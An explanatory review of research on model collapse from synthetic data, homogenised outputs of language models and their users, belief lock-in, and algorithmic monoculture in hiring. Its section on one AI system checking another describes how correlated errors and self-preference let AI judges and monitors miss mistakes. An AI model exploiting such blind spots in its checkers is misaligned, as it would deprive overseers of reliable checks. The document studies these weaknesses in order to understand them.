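*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the reassuring result about accumulation. It finds that in a regression setting even 1 per cent synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. In a simpler case, if one in every hundred height measurements comes from an instrument that reads 10 centimetres too high, the average ends up 0.1 centimetres too high, however many measurements there are. The error doesn't grow, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues would not call this collapse,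 but extra data eventually stop helping because they can't remove it. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) had already treated collapse as a change in scaling laws, the regular relationships between the amount of training data and a model's performance.

Whether such a floor exists depends on whether the errors in synthetic data persist. The faulty instrument never improves, so its errors do. In the single-number model of Amin and colleagues, each synthetic batch is as good as the model that produced it, so better models supply better data. The web has some of both, since old model-written pages stay online with their mistakes while newer models add pages of their own. The height of the floor also matters, since few people would worry about an error of a tenth of a centimetre.

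Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, trace much of the dispute to definitions. They read 28 papers and found eight meanings of collapse, including any rise in average error, endless growth in error, the loss of rare cases, and the appearance of material unlike anything in the original data. For example, two groups disagreed about a graph in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group counted any increase as collapse, while the other required endless growth and concluded that collapse had been avoided. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition.

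Schaeffer and colleagues give a forecast for each meaning. They think average error is unlikely to rise catastrophically, because developers keep old data, collect more and filter it better. They expect models to lose some rare cases, but can't say how many or how quickly. These forecasts depend on the researchers' judgement of which experiments are realistic, and they are not independent of the accumulation study, because Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both papers.

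They also calculate, from a word-counting model like the one above, that developers could train trillions of models on today's public text before noticing the onset of total collapse. Total collapse means that only one outcome is left, so the figure gives little reason to expect that facts appearing on a single page would survive that long.

### Checking synthetic data before reuse

Developers usually filter model output before training on it, using human reviewers, software checks or a stronger model. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a verifier that accepts or rejects each synthetic example. They trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. With the verifier, the model's digits eventually looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images, whereas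 their quality deteriorated badly without it.

The verifier improves the model by adding outside knowledge, so the improvement is limited by how accurate that knowledge is. Yi and colleagues prove, for linear regression, that the model converges on the verifier's own estimate. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and each round halves the model's distance from 11. A model that starts at 8 moves to 9.5, 10.25 and 10.6, and gradually approaches 11. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 and then climbs towards 1. A developer who stopped checking after two rounds would have seen only improvement. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but not the value it converges on. If many developers relied on the same verifier, their models would tend towards the same mistakes.

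Models also train on one another's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network with an arrow from each model to those that learn from it. A model that trains only on its own output collapses. So does a second model that learns from the first, even if it also receives human text, because it keeps learning from the first model's growing errors. But a model that never sees human text can remain stable if the only model it learns from trains on human text. The theory covers only models that retrain on the latest output and discard older data. In that case, a developer needs to know where its suppliers' data came from as well as its own.

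### How much training text is synthetic

The formulas above depend on the synthetic share of new data, which is hard to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. They put ChatGPT's output at a thousandth of all the words people produce. These figures are old and include unpublished text, so they do not give AI's share of the web.

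To estimate that share, researchers can run a detector on a sample of pages and correct for its mistakes:

AI share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 20 per cent of new web pages as AI-written. The true share is about 32 per cent if the detector catches 60 per cent of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones, but 12.5 per cent if it catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 10 per cent. Readers therefore need both error rates, measured on text from current models, to interpret an estimate. Even an accurate figure for the web would not give the share in a training set, because developers select and filter pages.

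*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool meant to detect synthetic text in a whole collection before anyone trains a model on it. The tool measures the variety of the vocabulary, the loss of rare phrases, and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models. It then compares the results with those for text from before AI writing became widespread. A simple alarm threshold produced about four times the intended rate of false alarms, but better calibration largely corrected this.

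Filters that look for model output can wrongly flag legal, medical and computer text because it is naturally repetitive. A filter that removes unusual human writing would cause the loss it is meant to prevent. In a small training test, Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from contamination, but they found a risk of harm from removing too much text.

The experiments described here used small or medium-sized research models, so they cannot show whether any deployed frontier model has degraded through this loop. To find out, researchers would need the developer's records of its training data and a comparison model trained without the synthetic data. Rising test scores would not rule out degradation. If rare cases made up 1 per cent of a test, and accuracy fell from 60 to 30 per cent on them but rose from 80 to 82 per cent on the rest, the overall score would still rise by 1.7 percentage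 points.

Xie and Hu suggest watching for falling variety in a model's output and for early losses on rare subjects. Measuring variety alone can mislead, since the three models that became incoherent in Liu and Han's experiment kept high variety scores. Developers would need to test rare subjects separately, asking each new model the same questions.

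## Similar outputs from AI and growing similarity among its users

A chatbot may suggest the same few names to everyone who asks it to name a bakery, and a rival company's chatbot may suggest them too. But bakery names become more alike only if owners accept the suggestions and would have chosen more varied names on their own. Evidence that one model repeats itself doesn't show that different models give similar answers, and neither finding shows homogenisation (a fall in variety) among people. A feedback loop also requires later models to learn from the more uniform names.

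*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research in which human-written essays added about two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays did. The research compared people with a model, so it cannot show whether people become more similar when they use one.

### How alike models' answers are

The best-known evidence on how similar models' outputs are comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 requests that could each be answered well in many ways. The requests come from WildChat, a public record of conversations on a free ChatGPT site. They put 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

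To compare the answers, they used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two answers with embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

On the similarity scale used by Jiang and colleagues, identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. In the paper's main example, 25 models gave 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. When plotted, the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

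Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute that description. They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 mostly newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of answers, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in only 13.6 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some answers offered several comparisons. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected, the river's share was 90.2 per cent and weaving's was 3.3 per cent. The answers have one dominant idea and many rare ones. That is hardly more varied than two clusters, but it suggests that a different prompt might bring out the rare ideas. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which makes it a favourable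 example for showing similarity.

Their more serious objection is to the baseline, because two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, and so will nearly always be more alike than answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. Among all of Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs, 61.2 per cent exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method (a rule for choosing among likely next words) meant to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but these pairs still exceed the threshold two to three times as often as pairs in the stricter baseline.

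Schaeffer and colleagues also reproduced the original measurement, finding an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. They question what this means, because neither study compared the models' answers with people's. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of people might also favour that metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

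Two other studies compare models with people. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. Most models answered each request eight times. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 per cent of responses. The models answered "oak" 95 per cent of the time for trees and "hammer" 95 per cent of the time for tools. Asked simply to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time.

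For 20 of the categories, Parikh used the first answer each student gave in surveys that asked US students to list examples. The most common answer made up an average of 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. To separate agreement between models from repetition by each model, Parikh also gave every model one vote per category, for its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories where this was possible, the top answer received 75 per cent of the models' votes and 34 per cent of the students'. The comparison is imperfect because the students were making lists, and did so around 2004. One-word answers are also weak evidence about essays or advice.

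Models are not all becoming more alike over time. Parikh found that answers became more conventional across releases in four of six major model families, but recent Claude models from Anthropic became less conventional. Parikh found no clear overall trend when comparing models of similar size.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared longer answers in 13 languages, using 390 requests, 23 models whose developers publish the trained parameters, and about three human answers per request. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Switching models therefore closed about half of the gap in variety between a single model and people. Model answers were about four times as long as human ones, but a single model's answers were also more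 alike than people's on a simpler measure, which counted shared letter sequences in the first 500 characters.

Basque was the only language in which different people gave more similar answers than different models did. It was also among the models' weakest languages, and the gap between models and people was generally larger in languages a model handled well. Some very small models looked varied only because their answers were incoherent. With these two studies, the evidence that models repeat themselves is strong. The evidence that different models give more similar answers than different people do is reasonably good, though the human samples are small or old.

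### Why post-training narrows answers

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and at that stage it can continue a sentence in many ways. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns to produce answers that people rate highly, often with the help of a reward model that predicts their ratings.

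A common form of preference tuning has a simple formula for its ideal result. If the model gives answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*) before tuning, and the answer earns reward *r*(*y*), its new probability is proportional to:

*p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

Here β sets how closely the model must keep to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model compares time to a river twice as often as to a thief. If both answers earn the same reward, the odds stay at 2 to 1. If the river answer earns 0.2 more reward and β is 0.1, the odds rise to about 15 to 1.

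Small errors in the reward used to tune a model can remove good answers from its output. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward models' scores matched the human ratings less closely among answers that people considered about equally good. Tuning a model on these scores would favour some good answers over others that people rate about as highly.

Much of the narrowing can happen before preference tuning. Parikh tested successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, a model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. Before post-training, 23 per cent of its answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models. The share rose to 54 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 57 per cent in the final version. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer the question at all. The earliest version already ranked the common answer first among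 the leading candidates in 68 per cent of categories, so fine-tuning mostly strengthened an existing preference.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that models lose variety at different stages of post-training. One model line lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning and another in preference tuning. A version that skipped both stages and learned only from rewards for its answers (reinforcement learning) typically kept 94 per cent of the original variety. Developers can therefore influence how much variety a model keeps.

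It's less clear why models from different companies produce similar outputs. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data and training on other models' output as possible causes, but didn't test either. If training on other models' output is a cause, the process behind model collapse would also make different models more alike.

### What happens to people's work

Several studies have found that when people used AI, individuals did better but the group became less varied. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found this when they tested how story ideas from a model affected writers. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) summarises their experiment, and *Epitome* (2025) repeated it in Chinese with the same result. *AI and jobs* (2025) reviews research that found the same pattern in brainstorming and among 52,000 chess players who used AI analysis, and *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026)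 describes a study that found it among scientists.

| Activity | Individual result | Collective variety |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories, 2024 | More novel and useful, most of all for the least creative writers | Stories more alike |
| The same experiment in Chinese | More creative, especially for less creative writers | Work 9 to 11 per cent more similar |
| Ideas for toys | Rated more creative | 6 per cent of ideas unique, against 100 per cent without AI |
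| Chess | Better performance | Players converged on similar opening moves |
| Scientific research | Three to five times the output and citations | Fewer topics studied |

Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) explain in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* that the two results are compatible because novelty is a property of a single work, while diversity is a property of a population. A surprising twist can improve every story in a collection, but the collection is worse if every story has the same twist. The toy result is an extreme case from the brainstorming research. The chess and science results are also weaker evidence of causation, because players and scientists who chose to use AI may already have differed from those who didn't.

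Studies of writing suggest that style narrows more readily than content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which language models kept the core content but made the writing more uniform. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that research abstracts written since the arrival of language models carry weaker traces of their authors' native languages. The traces faded much further when a model rewrote every abstract, but few researchers use AI that thoroughly.

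AI's effect on the variety of people's ideas depends on whether the person or the model supplies them. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from a model, and others thought of their own metaphor and let the model help explain it. The researchers then measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others, so a higher figure means less variety.

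| Writers | No AI | AI supplies ideas | AI refines the writer's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Without AI, the non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than the native speakers. This difference was no longer detectable when a model supplied the ideas, although independent raters gave individual writers higher marks in that case. The difference remained when the model only refined the writers' ideas. But when Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, the refined answers were more alike than those written without AI, so the ideas stayed varied but were expressed in more similar ways.

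Most of these experiments measure work that people did with access to AI. That work could become more alike even if people's own ideas stayed just as varied. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) cites follow-up research in which some similarity persisted after AI assistance ended. In the paper's own analysis, variety fell as more of a population adopted the same assistant.

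### Whether the loop could fix beliefs in place

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how such effects could feed back into AI. People adopt beliefs from a model, developers train the next model on what people now write, and that model repeats the beliefs with more confidence. Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" for a state in which a belief is dominant and very hard to dislodge.

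In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown number. Each person takes a noisy measurement every round. The AI combines people's estimates, giving each person's confidence a weight of λ₁. People then combine the AI's estimate with their own measurements, giving the AI's confidence a weight of λ₂. They treat its estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own views, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI learns from this inflated confidence and passes it back. One trip from people to the AI and back multiplies the confidence by:

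(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this quantity, the loop gain, is above 1, the group is certain to miss the truth, however many measurements people take. If it is 1 or less, the group eventually reaches the truth. New measurements add confidence at a steady rate, while repeated confidence compounds, so when the gain is above 1, chance errors from the early rounds outweigh everything people learn later. With 100 people, the gain is exactly 1 when both weights are 0.1 and 1.21 when both are 0.11.

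If the AI adds up its users' confidence, as the model assumes, each added person raises the gain, so the threshold seems very easy to pass. If it averaged their confidence instead, with a weight of 1/(*N* − 1) for each person, the gain would equal λ₂ for a group of any size. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI's estimate more than their own. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust may fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking and knowledge from other sources work against lock-in.

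They also simulated the process with 100 agents played by GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising the agents' views. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, opinions started well spread out and ended close together near one extreme. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but probably overstates its strength in people, since in Dong and Yakura's experiment every group of writers simulated by a language model was less varied than every human group.

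Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in a year of WildChat data, which contained 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. They extracted the concepts in users' messages that related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. The trend in variety turned downwards on each of the three dates they could test when the site switched to a new version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures pointed to a fall in variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

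The messages people send to an AI system can become more alike even if no one's beliefs change, for example when most new users want help with marketing copy. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found large changes in what WildChat users asked for between March 2023 and September 2024. Requests to write text rose from 22.8 to 55.3 per cent of conversations, while simple factual questions fell from 32.2 to 16.6 per cent. Heavy users were also greatly over-represented in WildChat. In a separate sample of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, individual habits barely changed, and the trends across the service came mostly from new users who behaved differently.

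A gradual change in users or tasks would not by itself change the trend on the day of an update. But an update could attract new users or make the model better at some tasks, which would change the messages people send for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. The analysis that followed individual users rules out new arrivals as the explanation, but it may not rule out a change in what existing users ask for, and its results were weaker. Qiu and colleagues also assumed that new versions had learned from users' changed ideas, so they did not observe users influencing the models. The WildChat result is therefore not good evidence of lock-in, though it is a reason to run a better test.

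Qiu and colleagues recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies are well placed to run. A company could keep a random group of users on the old version after an update. It could later ask both groups to write about the same subjects without AI, to distinguish changes in their ideas from changes in their tasks.

### What keeps variety up

Changing the prompt makes answers more varied, though less than some measures suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several rewordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. Among answers whose main idea they could classify, the strongest rewordings cut the share of the most common idea from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, but about twice as many answers could not be classified. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.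 Asking for something unusual can also make a different answer common. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian made up 44 per cent of the answers.

Changing how models sample words has had limited success in making their output more varied. Raising a model's temperature makes it choose unlikely words more often. In Dong and Yakura's simulations, this increased variety until it levelled off below that of every human group. Only GPT-4o mini at the highest temperature went further, and about one in seven of its words was gibberish. After a sampling method called min-p failed in their own test, Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p has never been shown to increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

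Letting people think of the ideas themselves has the clearest benefit for the variety of their work. Compared with working alone, receiving ideas from AI raised Dong and Yakura's similarity measure by 0.036, while having AI refine people's own ideas raised it by 0.007, a difference that could be due to chance. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* also reports that work stays more varied when people work with the AI in smaller steps and when different people have different assistants.

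Writers have little reason to choose these methods, because AI ideas earn them better ratings. The loss of variety mainly affects other people, so it is an externality. Dong and Yakura found one exception, in which non-native speakers worked with the AI in their own language and both their ratings and the group's variety benefited. Only 84 writers did this, all by choice, so the result needs to be confirmed in a randomised test.

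## Many decisions made by the same or similar models

When organisations use the same or similar models to make decisions, they can all reject the same person. Suppose someone applies to ten firms that each reject 30 per cent of applicants. If the firms decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same model with the same cut-off, the chance is 30 per cent. Each firm rejects 30 per cent of applicants in both cases, so it could not detect the difference from its own records.

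Most real cases of monoculture fall between these extremes, because firms often use related models rather than identical ones. The chance that every firm rejects the same person then depends on how correlated the models' errors are, meaning how much more often they make mistakes on the same cases than they would by chance.

### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can harm the firms as well. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's staff. The two firms' staff make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available. Total welfare is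 the combined value of the two people hired.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1. In the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely. If the multiplier for each such pair is 0.5 for staff and 0.46 for the algorithm, staff put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. A firm's hire is then worth, on average:

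| This firm uses | Rival uses staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| The algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then averages 2.236, which is less than the 2.241 they would get if both used staff. The firm that chooses second has to take the next name on a list that may be wrong, whereas its own staff would have reassessed the remaining candidates. As a result, the best candidate goes unhired 12.7 per cent of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6 per cent when both use staff. Total welfare is highest when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses staff.

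Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if two conditions hold, then for staff of any accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect. One condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better, on average, than its second. The other is that the firm that chooses second does better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking.

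The theorem does not establish that the loss is large or common. In the example, the loss is 0.25 per cent and occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first about 59.3 to 60.5 per cent of the time. One firm would keep using its staff if the algorithm were less accurate, and both firms would gain from sharing it if it were more accurate. A perfect algorithm would always get the two best candidates hired. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) makes the same point about the theorem and derives limits on the size of the loss.

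### Rejection by every firm

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of the harm to individuals, which they call outcome homogenisation:

ratio = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' separate failure rates

If one lender rejects 20 per cent of applicants and another rejects 30 per cent, independent decisions would leave 6 per cent rejected by both. If 15 per cent are actually rejected by both, the ratio of actual to expected joint rejections is 2.5. A ratio of 1 means that joint failures are as common as independence predicts. The ratio grows rapidly with the number of systems, reaching about 51,000 for the ten identical firms above, so it is a poor way to compare markets of different sizes.

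In tests on three datasets, Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made models fail the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that an applicant rejected by one employer may still be hired by another, even if all employers rank applicants the same way. After the first firm hires the top candidate, the next firm hires the second, and so on until the vacancies are filled. Monoculture may therefore change who is unemployed without changing how many people are. The calculation with ten firms applies better to lenders, or to a first round of screening with a fixed cut-off, than to final hiring.

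The best field evidence comes from first-round screening of job applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. Its models differed between positions, but most of the games were the same, and an applicant's results stayed on file for 330 days.

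Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation for any of them. Among those who applied for ten, 4 per cent received none. Both rates were higher than independent decisions would have produced. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52. But if applicants kept to positions connected to those they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1 per cent, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

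Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections there matched the independent baseline, which suggested that the shared vendor caused the excess at pymetrics. But the designers of the earlier experiment made the fictitious applicants equally appealing, so even employers with identical standards would have had little reason to reject the same ones. This weakens the comparison, because real applicants differ, and unrelated but competent assessors would often reject the same weak candidates. The data show that one vendor's decisions are correlated, but not how much of the correlation would disappear if employers used different vendors.

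Combining data from many employers can also hide harm to groups. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, which satisfies the US guideline that a group's rate should be at least four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest. But 10.6 per cent of individual positions did not meet the guideline for Black applicants.

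### Language models that make the same mistakes

Employers could buy AI systems from different companies and still get similar decisions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public set of model tests. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where the questions usually had ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

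Agreement was higher between models that came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after allowing for these factors. Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

Kim and colleagues had 20 language models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, 20 firms advertised the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If the firms had picked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have got none. If they had all used the same model, 75 per cent would have got none.

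A second simulation gave each firm one vacancy and let applicants choose between offers. Sharing a model then helped the applicants who found jobs, because the favoured ones received several offers and could take the one they liked best. It also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Applicants who sent 30 applications instead of one were about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model. Firms did best when they used the latest models from different companies. Choosing models at random would have given more variety, but the accuracy of the latest models mattered more.

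Post-training, which can narrow a single model's answers, may also make different models agree more. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten models before and after post-training. Each model read a job advertisement and two candidate profiles and chose which candidate to call back. The researchers varied the name and graduation date on one profile to signal race, sex and age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models called that candidate back less than half the time. The share of candidates excluded rose from 5.6 per cent before post-training to 17.3 per cent after.

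Most of the increase came from closer agreement about things other than race, sex and age, probably qualifications, so it is not necessarily bad. Every model was also given the same two candidates, so ten perfect judges would all have rejected the weaker one, excluding about half of all candidates. The age gap is more worrying because the profiles were otherwise identical. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1 per cent of older candidates and 14.5 per cent of younger ones. Bone and colleagues used short synthetic profiles and fairly small models, so the size of the gap may differ in real recruitment.

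### When one AI system checks another

Correlated errors also weaken checks on AI systems. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 10 per cent of cases and a second model, which checks its work, is wrong equally often. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 per cent of cases. If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the share is:

0.1² + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9

If *r* is 0.39, both models are wrong in 4.5 per cent of cases, so the check misses more than four times as many mistakes as its users might expect.

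Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. Averaging the scores of *n* independent judges divides the variance of their error by *n*. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of *r*, averaging divides it only by the effective number of judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. At the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.391).

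Choosing judges from different model families makes them somewhat less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its panel of 21 judges was equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, but still did better than any single judge.

A judge can also favour models that resemble it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the resemblance by comparing how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

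similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would both be right or both be wrong in 82 per cent of cases if their errors were independent. If they actually do so in 91 per cent of cases, halfway between 82 and 100, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

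In one study, nine models judged the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more like itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) later found that panels of AI judges favoured models from their own family in all four families it tested.

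In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, people may rely on AI checkers most where the checkers are least independent of the models they check. However, the models compared are now old, and the researchers did not establish why similarity rises with capability.

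### How much agreement chance explains

Models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Suppose two models share no parts and neither has influenced the other. Each gets 90 per cent of easy questions right and 50 per cent of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Each model is then wrong 30 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two error rates predicts that both will be wrong on 9 per cent of questions, but they are both wrong on 13 per cent.

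In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues had used, with a baseline that allows for difficulty. The estimated correlations shrank considerably, and some became slightly negative. The criticism is more credible because Nikhil Garg also worked on the earlier study and Manish Raghavan helped develop the theory of monoculture.

A baseline that adjusts for question difficulty can also hide real monoculture. Researchers usually estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues compared only OpenAI's models, the models' shared mistakes made the questions look hard, so the models looked independent. The correlation reappeared when models from other companies were included. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend that researchers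 justify their baseline in advance, include varied models and questions, and check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

The results on the Helm data could not show whether the models were independent or all so similar that the test could not detect their dependence. The results on the Hugging Face data were clearer, with models clustering by developer and family but not by overall accuracy or subject strengths, so some monoculture remained.

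An applicant whom every firm wrongly rejects suffers the same harm whether the firms' models share a flaw or her case is hard to judge, but the remedy differs. If the models share a flaw, a different model could help her, but if her case is hard to judge, the firms need better information about her.

### Making failures more independent

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether developers can make several models fail independently when they have only one dataset. The most reliable method is to train each model on separate data. If a model trained on one sample has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a particular person, three models trained on separate samples of that size have a 0.1 per cent chance of all misjudging that person. But dividing a fixed dataset leaves less data for each model, which may make each one less accurate.

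Developers can also train several models on the same data with different random choices. This works when a mistake depends mainly on those choices, but not when the data lack the necessary information. If a qualified group makes up one in 1,000 people, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them. Every model trained on that sample could then reject the whole group. A sample three times as large would cut the chance to 5 per cent.

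Regulators could look for joint failures, but audits usually examine one system at a time. Bone and colleagues propose standard tests that would let a regulator compare the biases of different firms' systems. They also suggest that firms use their own post-training data instead of common public datasets. No one has yet tested either proposal in a real hiring market.

### Whether adoption reinforces monoculture

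In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, each firm adopts the shared algorithm because it benefits from doing so, not because others have adopted it. In the example with three candidates, a firm gains 0.035 by switching from staff to the algorithm when its rival uses staff, but only 0.007 when its rival already uses the algorithm. One firm's adoption therefore has a balancing effect, because it weakens the other's reason to adopt.

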